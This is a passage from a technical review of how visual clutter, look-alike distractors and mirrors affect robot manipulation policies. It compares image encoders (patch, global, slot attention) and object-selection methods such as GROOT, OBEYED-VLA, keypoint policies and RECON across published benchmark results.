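The small cost of same-colour distractors in *LIBERO-VPro* seems to contradict the large colour effect in small ACT policies. A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let m be the target's usual position along a line and c the average position of everything in the target's colour. Suppose the policy sends the gripper to

a = (1 − w)m + wc

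where w is the influence of colour. If the target always stands at m during training and no other object shares its colour, then c equals m and every value of w fits the demonstrations perfectly.

If the target stays at m and a distractor of the same colour and size is added 20 cm away, the average position c shifts by 10 cm, so the gripper misses by 10w cm. If the target instead moves 10 cm with no distractor, c again shifts by 10 cm. The gripper should now move the full 10 cm, but it falls short by 10(1 − w) cm.

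| Influence of colour, w | Error with a same-colour distractor | Error when the target moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 cm | 9 cm |
| 0.9 | 9 cm | 1 cm |

The first policy makes almost no use of the target's appearance, so a look-alike can hardly mislead it. A benchmark that leaves the target in its usual place would therefore give this policy an excellent score for robustness to colour, even though it recognises the target no better than the second policy.

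LIBERO comes close to this situation, since the target never moves in most of its object-picking tasks. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the object-picking tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the cases they examined, the robot still fetched the original object, such as the alphabet soup when it was asked for the butter. A policy that uses neither the target's name nor its appearance can't confuse the target with another object that shares them.

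Results are very different when a policy can't succeed by remembering where the target is. In Zhang and colleagues' scenes, a nearby object of similar colour and shape lowered π0.5's success rate by 57 percentage points, whereas a same-colour distractor in *LIBERO-VPro* lowered it by about 4. The objects and set-ups also differ, so remembered positions may not account for the whole difference. To measure colour reliance properly, a benchmark has to vary the target's position in both training and testing, so that the policy needs the target's appearance to find it. It then has to add distractors without moving the target any further.

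### Clutter in rooms that no policy has seen

To avoid familiar layouts, Guru and colleagues test policies in simulated homes they weren't trained in. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* covers 1,009 indoor scenes and 413 objects, and randomizes the positions of the robot, the external camera and the objects. In one task, the robot has to lift an object closely surrounded by others. Before including a scene, the team checks that a planner given all the objects' positions can complete the task, which rules out physically impossible scenes.

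All five policies had low success rates, ranging from 2.8% for π0 to 18.0% for DreamZero, with π0.5 at 14.1% and MolmoAct2 at 17.2%. With five or more distractors close to the target, each policy's success rate was less than half its rate with none nearby. Success fell almost steadily as the number of nearby distractors rose, without the plateau that Rasouli and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Guru and colleagues count only distractors near the target, where each additional object is more likely to block the view or the gripper.

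They also sorted a random sample of 200 scenes by type of failure. Going for the wrong object accounted for nearly all of the drop in success between scenes with at most one distractor near the target and scenes with more. The layouts were unfamiliar, so remembered positions can't explain this the way they can in LIBERO. Large policies evidently confuse objects when they have to find the target by sight.

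Guru and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is a lack of dense clutter in the training data. They used an AI model to count the objects near the target in 396 randomly chosen DROID episodes, and found four or more in about 17% of them and five or more in 9%. They didn't test this explanation by training a policy on more cluttered data.

One of their own results suggests that data are only part of the explanation. TiPToP, a modular planner that uses a vision-language model, succeeded almost twice as often as the best policy but also got significantly worse as clutter increased. It isn't an end-to-end policy, so a poor fit between demonstrations and test scenes can't explain its decline in the same way. Recognising objects among clutter and reaching between them are also hard in themselves.

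The simulated results agree fairly well with real ones. Guru and colleagues compared them with 295 physical attempts in scenes with medium to heavy clutter and found a correlation of 0.79 across five policies. That is weak evidence on its own, since a correlation this strong among five policies would occur by chance about one time in nine. But the policies also ranked in the same order in simulation and in the physical tests, which would happen by chance one time in 120.

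### Mirrors, and the panels that imitate them

Mirrors add reflections that look almost identical to real objects but cannot be picked up. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, placed one or two upright mirrors beside the workspace, or made the tabletop reflective, in eight tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. Averaged over the three set-ups, the success rates of four robot policies fell by 40.6 to 56.7 percentage points.

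For two of the policies, the team repeated the tests with non-reflective panels of the same size in the same places. They report in how many of 120 matched pairs of attempts the policy failed only with the mirror, and in how many it failed only with the panel. Adding the difference, as a share of the pairs, to the success rate with mirrors gives the rate with panels.

| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Plain panels | Mirrors |
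|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one panel or mirror | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two panels or mirrors | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one panel or mirror | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two panels or mirrors | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

Most of the drop with one mirror therefore comes from the panel itself rather than its reflections. A plain panel lowered the policies' performance by 42 and 38 points, and making it reflective lowered it by only another 4 and 8. With two mirrors, the reflections accounted for 19 and 33 points of the drop. Oddly, two plain panels did less harm than one, and there is no obvious reason for this in the experiment.

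Liu and colleagues report that half or more of the failures specific to mirrors involved no contact with the mirror or the panel, which supports their view that reflections mislead the policies about where things are. The loss caused by the panels themselves matters just as much for the study of clutter, because a blank panel at the edge of the table resembles neither the target nor anything else in the task. With one mirror, the policies touched it in 34% and 28% of attempts. If they touched the single panel about as rarely, collisions can't explain the whole loss, and the unfamiliar look of the scene must have contributed.

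The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacles, yet success fell from 72.5% to 27.5% for VPP2 and from 66.7% to 4.2% for Rex-M1 Preview. In a closer study of three grasping tasks, VPP2 closed its gripper away from the object and lifted it empty in 95.6% of attempts on the mirrored tabletop, which it never did on the ordinary table. But the mirrored finish also changes the look of the whole table, and a new table texture was among the most harmful changes for Xie and colleagues' policy. The mirror study had no non-reflective control for this set-up. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials without mirrors, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

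### General-purpose models in control of a robot

The fifth system in the mirror test was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that controls the arm by examining camera images and calling motion tools. Its success rate was 65.0% without mirrors, 62.5% with one mirror, 52.5% with two and 47.5% on the mirrored tabletop. The average drop was 10.8 points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.0), far smaller than for the robot policies. Astra made only 40 attempts per set-up, and Liu and colleagues warn against ranking the systems because the systems had different limits on how long they could work.

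Astra touched the upright mirrors more often than any other system, in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two, but it seems to have compensated by correcting its course. In a separate test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block away from the block's reflection. Astra repeatedly changed course after hitting the mirror, and it separated the block from its reflection in all 15 attempts. VPP2 also hit the mirror often, but in one arrangement it failed to move the block at all.

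Astra has a different weakness, which is imprecise control. On the full RoboDojo benchmark, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 30.5% of attempts in the generalisation category, compared with 10.95% for DM0.5, the best dedicated robot policy overall. In the precision category, Astra succeeded in 4.0% of attempts and DM0.5 in 16.75%. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes the same combination of semantic strength and imprecise control. The RoboDojo categories don't isolate the effect of distractors, so they don't show whether Astra would choose the right object on a crowded table. Even if it did, its imprecise movements could make the grasp fail.

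## Controlled comparisons of image representations: whole-image, patch and object-slot features

A policy can respond only to what its image encoder passes on, so several teams have tried to reduce the effect of clutter by changing the encoder and keeping the rest of the policy the same. They compare three kinds of encoding. A global encoding summarises the whole image in one vector. A dense encoding keeps one vector per image patch, as ACT does. A slot encoding condenses the patches into a few vectors called slots, each meant to hold one object. In the main comparison below, dense encodings typically have 196 vectors per image and slot encodings typically have 10.

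A whole-image vector mixes the target and a stray mug in the same numbers. A patch grid represents them separately but doesn't indicate which patches belong to the same object. A slot encoder groups features by object before the policy receives them.

### How slot attention divides an image

Most current slot encoders use a method from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts with N patch vectors xᵢ and K slots sⱼ, whose initial values are random draws from one learned distribution. Each round begins by scoring every patch against every slot:

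Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Here k and q are learned linear maps, and D is the length of the vectors they produce. The score is high if patch i matches the current content of slot j. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1. If a patch scores 3, 1 and 1 with three slots, its shares are about 79%, 11% and 11%. A slot can gain share of a patch only if other slots lose some of theirs, so researchers say the slots compete. In ordinary attention, the sum runs over the patches instead, so every slot could concentrate on the same conspicuous object.

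Next, each slot takes the average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

where v is another learned linear map. A small recurrent network uses uⱼ to update the slot, and the next round begins. Locatello and colleagues use three rounds. A slot that starts slightly closer to the mug than the others gains more of the mug's patches, comes to resemble the mug more, and gains still more of them in the next round. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the procedure as a learned form of soft k-means, a standard clustering method that repeatedly assigns points to centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.

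Training needs no labels. A decoder tries to reconstruct the image from the slots. Newer versions for real photographs reconstruct the features of a pretrained image network instead. Each slot can hold only limited information, so reconstruction is easier when patches that belong together share a slot. But a slot that holds the bowl helps the reconstruction as much as one that holds the cup, so this training doesn't identify the object the robot needs. The order of the slots is also arbitrary, so the policy has to recognise the right slot by its contents.

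Each patch's shares across the slots add up to 1, so the patches of an unfamiliar distractor have to go into some slot. All slots start from the same distribution, so an engineer can change the number of slots after training if scenes become more cluttered. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six simple objects, then ran it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten.

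### Networks that outline objects

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) provide indirect evidence that slots might help in clutter. They used 15 pretrained image networks as encoders, kept the networks' weights frozen during policy training, and tested the policies on ten simulated tasks with new lighting, new textures, or one, three or nine distractors. Networks designed for robot manipulation had no advantage, and the best of them ranked seventh.

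Among vision transformers, the best predictor of success in altered scenes was how well the network's attention outlined objects, which it had not been trained to do. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the area where the attended region and the true object overlap divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels have an index of 50/150, or one third. Accuracy at classifying photographs predicted robustness poorly, as did a preference for shape over texture.

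The transformers with the highest index also had the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew. This doesn't show that distractors hurt them least, since a policy that starts with a higher success rate can stay ahead even if its rate falls more. On a physical robot, ACT picked up a screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts with an encoder that outlines objects well and in 0 of 10 with one designed for control. The test varied the screwdriver's position and the lighting but added no objects, and ten attempts are too few to rule out chance.

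The 15 networks also differed in training data, size and training method, any of which could affect robustness. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, controlled for some of these differences by training networks of the same design on 241,000 images each. For two leading training methods, they found a correlation of 0.72 between how well a network outlined objects and how well it did at manipulation. Both got worse when the training images showed scenes with many objects instead of mostly single ones. But these tests did not alter the scenes, so outlining objects well may indicate a good encoder in general rather than a robust one in particular.

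### The same network with and without slots

Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, tested slots directly. They froze each encoder and trained a policy of the same design on its output. The policy is a transformer that accepts any number of image vectors, along with the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Their slot encoder adds slot attention to DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The slot attention was trained on ordinary photographs in one version and on robot videos in another.

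The simulated tests used MetaWorld, a benchmark of tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer. Each encoder had three training runs, with 50 rollouts per task. The physical tests used a Franka arm and four tasks, such as stacking bowls in a pan, with 50 demonstrations of each. The table gives success rates in altered scenes. The first three encoders output grids of patch features.

| Encoder | MetaWorld, distractors | MetaWorld, textures | MetaWorld, lighting | Physical arm, distractors | Physical arm, textures |
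|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOv2 with slots | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 with robot-trained slots | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

In MetaWorld, adding slots to DINOv2 helped with new textures and lighting but cut success among distractors from 39% to 21%. Learning the slots from robot videos raised that rate to 46%, but the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, so these slots aren't clearly better than plain DINOv2. Theia had the highest success rate with distractors present. It combines what several vision models have learned, including one that matches images with text. Chapin and colleagues suggest that this link to language helps the policy ignore irrelevant patches, but they didn't test this explanation.

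The comparison with plain DINOv2 also depends on how the policy uses DINOv2. An earlier study, *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), gave the policy a single global vector from DINOv2, and the policy succeeded in 11% of attempts among distractors. That study reports that the global vector always did better than the patch grid, whereas the 2026 study reports that the grid was consistently better. The other encoders tested in both studies have the same MetaWorld success rates, so the later study seems to reuse the earlier runs. The success rate for slots is 21% in both papers, which is almost twice the rate for plain DINOv2 in the earlier paper and about half the rate in the later one.

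### Why the physical results differ

On the Franka arm, slots beat both DINOv2 and Theia when distractors were present. Each figure comes from 48 rollouts, so 27% is about 13 successes and 6% is about 3. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The lead over ResNet-50, which had about 7 successes, is less certain because the Wilson intervals overlap (17 to 41% for slots and 7 to 27% for ResNet-50).

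Much of the slot policy's advantage over DINOv2 was already there without distractors. In the original scenes, the policy with slots succeeded in 48% of attempts, which Chapin and colleagues describe as 20% better than DINOv2. If they mean percentage points, DINOv2 succeeded in about 28%. Distractors lowered the two policies' success rates by almost the same amount, 21 and 22 points. DINOv2 lost a far larger share of its original rate, and starting from about 28%, it couldn't have lost many more points.

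The 2025 study doesn't show the same advantage. It used a cheaper arm, five other tasks and a version of ACT, with 50 rollouts per encoder and condition. Theia succeeded in 32% of attempts both with and without distractors, while four slot encoders succeeded in 18 to 28% with distractors. The slot encoder that did best in the original scenes fell from 72% to 24% when distractors were added. With so few rollouts, Theia's lead with distractors could be chance, but these results don't support the claim that slots protect a physical robot from added objects.

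The evidence is more consistent for changes in appearance. Policies using the same slot encoder succeeded in 50% of attempts with new textures and 58% with new lighting, compared with 28% and 22% for Theia. This is likely because a new tablecloth mainly changes the background slots, whereas a new object must also be assigned to a slot.

Chapin and colleagues' 2026 study also included an encoder based on object masks, which failed to learn the tasks at all. For what it considered a fair comparison, the team had given the policy the objects' appearance but not their coordinates, and a robot can hardly pick up a cup without knowing where it is. The team also mentions unstable masks and slow processing, but the result provides little evidence about policies that receive both masks and positions.

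### Slot merging and the number of slots

To find out why distractors hurt the slot policies, Chapin and colleagues looked at which patches each slot had taken. The slots for the background and the robot arm changed little. But parts of the distractors often ended up in the slots that held the target or the gripper, a failure that the team calls slot merging. In one example from the 2025 study, the slot that should have held a hammer also took in a brown box. (*When Slots Compete* uses the same term for something else, a deliberate step in training that combines overlapping slots.)

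Each slot averages the features of the patches it takes in. If it takes in six patches of the target and four of a distractor, all weighted equally, the distractor supplies 40% of the average. The policy then receives a vector that mixes features of both objects, such as a hammer and a box. A large distractor can easily outweigh a small target because it can contribute more patches.

More slots should leave more room for the new objects. Chapin and colleagues kept the robot-trained encoder, which had learned with ten slots, frozen and trained a separate policy for each slot count they tried, from 4 to 20. The table gives success rates in MetaWorld.

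| Number of slots | Original scenes | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not stated | 34% |
| 10 | 76% | 46% |
| 20 | About 61% | 60% |

Distractors lower the policy's success rate by 30 percentage points with ten slots, but by only about one with twenty. However, the twenty-slot policy succeeds less often in the original scenes. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the extra slots split objects into parts when a scene has few objects, and that the policy has difficulty selecting the useful vectors from a larger set.

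Which number is better depends on how often the robot will meet clutter. If a share p of its scenes contains distractors, its average success rate in per cent is

10 slots: 76(1 − p) + 46p

20 slots: 61(1 − p) + 60p

The two perform equally well at p = 15/29, so twenty slots are better if more than about half of the scenes are cluttered. Even then, Theia has a higher success rate in MetaWorld, at 75% in the original scenes and 65% among distractors.

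Chapin and colleagues attribute merging to scenes with more objects than slots. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they also saw merging at the easiest of their three levels of clutter. An encoder that has never had to separate a hammer from a box may group them even when it has spare slots. The gain from robot videos supports this, because the number of slots didn't increase. An encoder trained with twenty slots from the start might also avoid some of the loss in the original scenes, but the study doesn't include one.

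### New positions instead of new objects

Later studies report large gains from slots, but mostly for changes other than added objects. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, trained policies on 1,000 demonstrations to pick up a simulated cube and move it to a goal. They tested the policies with the cube and goal in new random positions and no distractors. Policies with the same design succeeded in 55.0% of attempts when they used slots, 32.6% with a global vector and 31.7% with a 4-by-4 grid of patches.

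The team concludes that structure matters more than the number of vectors, since the grid had more vectors than the slots and did worse. But that grid kept only 16 of the 196 patches from each camera, and a small cube may fall largely between them, whereas the slots draw on all 196. The policy using the full grid succeeded in 1.0% of attempts, but because of limited memory, the team gave it one camera frame at a time instead of five and had it predict one action instead of ten. The study therefore doesn't fairly test slots against a full patch grid.

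Li, Chapin and colleagues also interpret the gap as shortcut learning. But the new positions came from the same random process as the training positions, so any correlation in the demonstrations would also hold in the tests. A simpler explanation is that a global vector locates the cube less precisely. Location certainly mattered, because giving the slot policy the goal's location in the images raised its success from 31% to 55%, about as much as switching from a global vector to slots did.

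On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the slot policy succeeded in only 5.3% of attempts. In 72%, it never grasped the cube. The team attributes this to the robot's arm, which hid the cube from one camera as it approached. The encoder kept no memory of where the cube had been. Clutter can also hide a target from a camera.

### Are the pretrained features doing the work?

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, studied robots that plan instead of imitating. A network predicts how the scene will change after each action, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The team saved a slot encoder at several points during its training and built a separate prediction network on each version. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, planning success rose with slot quality (correlation 0.96) until both levelled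 off. Longer training could also have improved other aspects of the encoder, so the correlation doesn't prove that better slots caused the improvement.

The slot model was the most robust to new colours and other visual changes, but a model that used pretrained patches without slots was almost as robust. A model that learned its image features from scratch did far worse. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore regard the frozen pretrained features as the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the slot model used DINOv3 and the patch model used the older DINOv2. Their tests included one added object, grey or magenta, but they report its results together with those for colour changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

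*Object-Centric Conditioning for Visuomotor Flow Matching* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SlotFlow, a policy that uses only two slots, one for the target and one for everything else. In a simulated box-closing task, SlotFlow succeeded in 50% of attempts with a new background and 52% when both the background and the lighting changed, compared with 12% and 18% for the policy it builds on. The team calls these changes "visual distractors", though they add no objects to the table. In a cube-pushing task, SlotFlow succeeded in 72% and 74% of attempts, compared with 72% in both conditions for the original policy.

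Unlike ordinary slots, SlotFlow's slots also had help from a pretrained model, which outlined the target in the training images. The policy receives the target's appearance and its position in the image. Position alone gave 22% in both conditions. Features averaged over the target's mask gave only 4% and 2%, but averaging removes most of the information about where the target is, much as in Chapin and colleagues' mask test. Each policy was trained only once, and SlotFlow has almost twice as many parameters as the original.

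### What swapping the encoder can isolate

If the demonstrations, policy design and test scenes stay the same, a difference in success must come from the encoder or from chance. But a slot encoder usually differs in several ways from the encoder it is compared with. Chapin and colleagues' slot encoder has extra training on photographs or robot videos, passes information from one frame to the next, and gives the policy 10 vectors instead of 196. Any of these differences could affect robustness, even without competition between slots.

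In an earlier experiment from *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025), a robot had to push a red cube among distractors that varied in colour and position during training. When the distractors took on new colours, success fell from 88% to 26% with R3M, a network pretrained on videos of people handling objects, but only from 69% to 55% with slots. The slot encoder, unlike R3M, had been trained on images from the robot's own demonstrations, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of slots from that of familiar images.

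A patch encoder can also improve without slots. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) added a small attention layer that learns from the demonstrated actions which patches to use. In simulation, policies with this layer succeeded much more often under new lighting and table textures, in some cases three times as often. However, *The Temporal Trap* (2025) reports no gain in altered scenes for two of the image networks tested with the same layer.

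This layer divides its attention over the patches, so it can give a distractor almost no weight, whereas slot attention has to assign the distractor to some slot. But the layer learns which patches to use from the demonstrations alone, so it may attend to an irrelevant object that predicts the action. The simulated tests didn't change any objects, so they don't show which of these effects is stronger in clutter.

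A stricter test of competition among slots would train two encoders on the same images, with the same number of vectors and the same memory of earlier frames. One would divide each patch among the slots, and the other would use ordinary attention. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) uses a similar control for masks, giving every method the same ones and varying only how the policy uses them.

Even that test would not show how slots help. The distractor tests in these studies measure overall success but don't record which object the robot reached for. A policy could choose the wrong object even with perfect slots, or choose the right one despite merged slots and then narrowly miss it. Distinguishing these failures would require using look-alike distractors and counting how often the robot touches each object first, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on π0.5.

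## Tests of policies told which objects matter

Slots learned without labels divide a scene into objects, but their training doesn't identify the object the robot needs. In other methods, a person marks the relevant objects or a vision-language model selects them from the instruction. The policy then learns from an input that keeps only those objects or emphasises them.

### Discarding everything but the task objects

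An early example is GROOT, which Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations*. After recording the demonstrations, a person scribbles on the task's objects in a single frame. One pretrained model turns the scribbles into outlines, and another tracks the outlines through the remaining frames. The system uses a depth camera to convert each outlined object into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on its visible surface. It measures the coordinates from the robot's base, so they stay the same if someone moves the camera and recalibrates it. The policy receives these points but not the rest of the image.

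The simulated tests used three LIBERO tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, three training runs and 20 rollouts per run. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks. BC-RNN uses the whole colour and depth image. VIOLA receives point clouds of everything a detector identifies as an object. MAE-Policy learns from image patches, some of which are hidden at random.

| Test scene | BC-RNN | VIOLA | MAE-Policy | GROOT |
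|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Background, easy | 25% | 74% | 56% | 69% |
| Background, hard | 0% | 18% | 30% | 68% |
| Camera angle, easy | 0% | 2% | 59% | 72% |
| Camera angle, hard | 0% | 2% | 33% | 58% |

The hard background had new lighting and a tablecloth with pictures of objects on it. VIOLA did slightly better than GROOT on the easy background but far worse on the hard one, probably because its detector can mistake the pictures for objects. It therefore helps to tell a policy which objects matter, not only where objects are.

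These simulated tests added no physical objects. The background test on a real arm had 30 rollouts for each of five tasks, but it combined new table colours, new lighting and distractors. GROOT's high success rates in that test don't show how much distractors alone would reduce its success.

Zhu and colleagues also built the method up step by step on one task. A policy using colour and depth images failed in all four altered scenes. Using point clouds of the objects and the robot helped with new backgrounds but not with new camera angles, which exposed parts of the arm that were missing from the training data. Leaving out the arm's points helped with small changes of angle. Hiding random groups of points during training helped with large changes, but modestly reduced performance on new backgrounds.

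Most real-world failures were grasps that missed by a few millimetres, but detection errors are a separate risk. To handle a new mug, GROOT compares every object in the scene with the mug that the person marked and picks the closest match. It always returns some object, so if the mug is missing, the policy may receive the points of a bowl instead. GROOT also assumes that the scene contains only one object of each relevant kind.

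### Selecting objects from the instruction

A policy that handles many targets needs a new selection of objects for each instruction. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) automates this selection with a system called OBEYED-VLA. A segmentation network outlines every object in the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, lists the objects that the instruction involves, such as the ketchup and the bin. The system then prints a number on each outlined region in the fixed camera's image, and Qwen3-VL returns the numbers of the regions that match the listed objects. Objects look unfamiliar from the wrist camera, so Qwen3-VL finds them there by comparing them with crops from the fixed camera's image.

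Another network then estimates the depth of each pixel, and the system keeps only the depth values inside the selected regions. The policy, either π0 or its variant π0-FAST, therefore receives the shape and position of the relevant objects but not their colour or texture.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on 2,000 demonstrations, 250 for each of eight grocery items. Each scene contained one item next to a bin. They trained four comparison models on the same demonstrations with ordinary images: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' GROOT.

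In the distractor test, the other items on the table also came from the eight training groceries, and each model had 100 rollouts per condition. Without distractors, every model had a success rate of at least 80%. The comparison models' success rates fell below 10% as the number of distractors rose. The π0 version of OBEYED-VLA had success rates of 92.7% with one distractor, 85.0% with four and 79.2% with seven.

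The training scenes explain much of the drop in success. With only one item on the table, "put whatever is there in the bin" fits all 2,000 demonstrations, so a policy doesn't need to use the name in the instruction. Some attempts must also have failed in other ways, such as collisions or missed grasps. With four distractors, ordinary π0 succeeded 5% of the time, while a policy that chose one of the five items at random and then handled it as well as in a clear scene would succeed at least 16% of the time.

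OBEYED-VLA makes the crowded test scene look like a training scene, with one item and a bin, so the policy itself may be no better at ignoring clutter. The result mainly shows that the segmentation network and Qwen3-VL usually select the right item, and that π0 can work from their output.

### Missing targets and spatial instructions

In another test, the table held a single item and the instruction named a different one, so the correct response was to pick up nothing. OBEYED-VLA did this in about 95% of 100 rollouts, compared with about 40% for π0.5 and 10 to 15% for the other models. The demonstrations contained no examples of refusal. OBEYED-VLA probably succeeded because Qwen3-VL found no matching region, so the policy's input contained nothing to grasp.

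The team also placed three items in a row and asked for the left, middle or right one. OBEYED-VLA succeeded about 75% of the time, more than 40 percentage points above the best comparison model, π0-FAST. Again, the ordinary policies could not learn what "left" refers to from single-item demonstrations, whereas Qwen3-VL had learned it elsewhere.

The ablations isolate each stage's contribution. "Matching across cameras" means crops from the fixed camera guide the selection in the wrist camera's image. Without it, Qwen3-VL searches each image independently.

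| Input to π0 | Four distractors | Spatial instructions | Four distractors, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Selected objects in colour | 71% | 37% | 57% |
| Selected objects in colour, with matching across cameras | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Selected objects as depth | 69% | 43% | 69% |
| Selected objects as depth, with matching across cameras | 85% | 73% | 78% |

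Selecting the objects accounts for most of the gain. Matching across cameras adds 12 to 16 points with familiar objects and 30 or more with spatial instructions. Replacing colour with depth makes almost no difference for familiar objects but adds 8 and 12 points for new ones. With 100 rollouts per cell, either of those two gains could be due to chance, though both are in the same direction.

A green coffee bag is on both the list of training objects and the list of "new" objects. Unless that is a mistake in the lists, the test was slightly easier than it appears.

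The most common failure was a poor grasp of the correctly selected item. Less often, one object partly hid another, and the segmentation network merged them. In one case, the network included a mayonnaise bottle in front of the mustard as part of the target in the fixed camera's image. The wrist camera still showed the mustard correctly, but the policy had no way to give the better image more weight, and the gripper hit the bottle. The same merging affected slots, although this segmentation network had learned from labelled images.

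Selection also takes time. One pass through the system took 0.78 seconds, including 0.15 for π0. The team reduced the delay by running some steps in parallel and repeating the selection only when the set of tracked objects changed. Rollouts then took about 13% longer than with ordinary π0.

### Reducing objects to a few points

Keypoint policies discard even more information. In *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026) describe each object by three to six points, such as the heel of a shoe. A person marks these points once on a reference image. Pretrained image networks then find them in new images, and a depth camera supplies their 3D positions. The policy receives only these positions and the state of the arm.

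The team tested the method on two real robots and five tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 rollouts. The altered scenes combined distractors with a new background colour.

| Policy input | Original conditions | New objects | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 74% | 56% | 10% |
| Object masks and depth | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Keypoints, matched in every frame | 88% | 68% | 70% |
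| Keypoints, tracked from the first frame | 76% | 74% | 74% |

The gap between policies given colour images and those given keypoints in altered scenes is far too large to be due to chance, but the test can't separate the effect of the distractors from that of the background colour. Keypoints also did no better than masks with depth, so reducing an object to a few points had no clear benefit over selecting it with a mask.

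In a further experiment, Lips and colleagues also gave the policy scores for how closely each keypoint's image features matched the reference points. On two tasks, success fell from 85% to 7%. They suspect that the network learned a shortcut by memorising the scores, which were easier to use than the keypoint positions because the positions were randomly shifted and rotated during training. Without these random changes, success with the scores was 65%. Additional input also made imitation worse in de Haan and colleagues' games, where the extra input was a number on the screen.

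Detection errors depend on how the system finds the points. Matching in every frame works poorly while the object is hidden, but it recovers as soon as the object is visible again. Tracking works better when the object is hidden briefly, but the points can drift or jump to another object of the same kind. A third version, which first detects whole objects, sometimes mistook an irrelevant part of the scene for the second target in tasks with two targets. Raising its confidence threshold doesn't reliably help, because a half-hidden target can score lower than a distractor.

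The image networks also had trouble with rotated objects. When objects could face any direction instead of staying within 30 degrees of a standard orientation, policies using matched keypoints fell from 77% to 35% on two tasks, while those using colour images fell only from 52% to 47%. A keypoint policy can therefore be robust to clutter but still sensitive to rotation.

Small errors in position are another weakness. *Point Policy* (2025) reports little or no loss when distractors appear in the background. But in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026), the same method scored 0% on five simulated tasks. The arm often moved toward the right object, but the points had shifted by a few millimetres to a couple of centimetres since training, enough to spoil a precise grasp. By contrast, *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) reports 80.0% success at picking a named target from several objects and 81.7% with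 one object present.

*ATK* (2025) learns a small set of keypoints together with the policy, by imitation, so a person doesn't have to choose them. But the demonstrations again determine what counts as relevant, so the method could pick a point on a bowl that stands beside the cup in every demonstration.

### Markers that people remove after training

A detector that runs during the task can fail during the task. Two related methods avoid this by using a person's marks only in training. In *RECON*, Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues (2024) have the teacher attach small radio beacons to the important objects. The network turns the arm's state x and the image y into features φ = f(x, y), and training minimises

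L = −E[log π(u | x, φ) + log h(b | φ)]

The first term rewards features that let the policy π predict the demonstrated action u. The second rewards features that let another network, h, predict the beacon's reading b. After training, the teacher removes the beacons, and the robot uses only its camera and joint positions.

The second term ensures that the features contain the marked object's position, but it doesn't remove other information from them or specify where in the image the position has to come from. In the earlier linear example, the cup is at x and the bowl is always at d = x + c, so a network can predict a beacon on the cup perfectly by computing d − c. The beacon alone therefore doesn't determine whether the policy follows the cup or the bowl.

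In RECON's robot test, the task was to put toast on a plate while a bowl stood elsewhere on the table. With a beacon on the plate, the teacher also spent four seconds moving the bowl around. This added 40 images with beacon readings but no actions, which Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues call play data. After four demonstrations, a plain policy still responded to both the plate and the bowl, whereas the policy that used beacons and play data delivered the toast accurately.

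Teaching took 75 seconds with beacons and play data and 66.4 seconds without them. The plain policy needed more than six demonstrations to do as well, which would add over 33 seconds. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole procedure, but part of the gain comes from varying the bowl's position.

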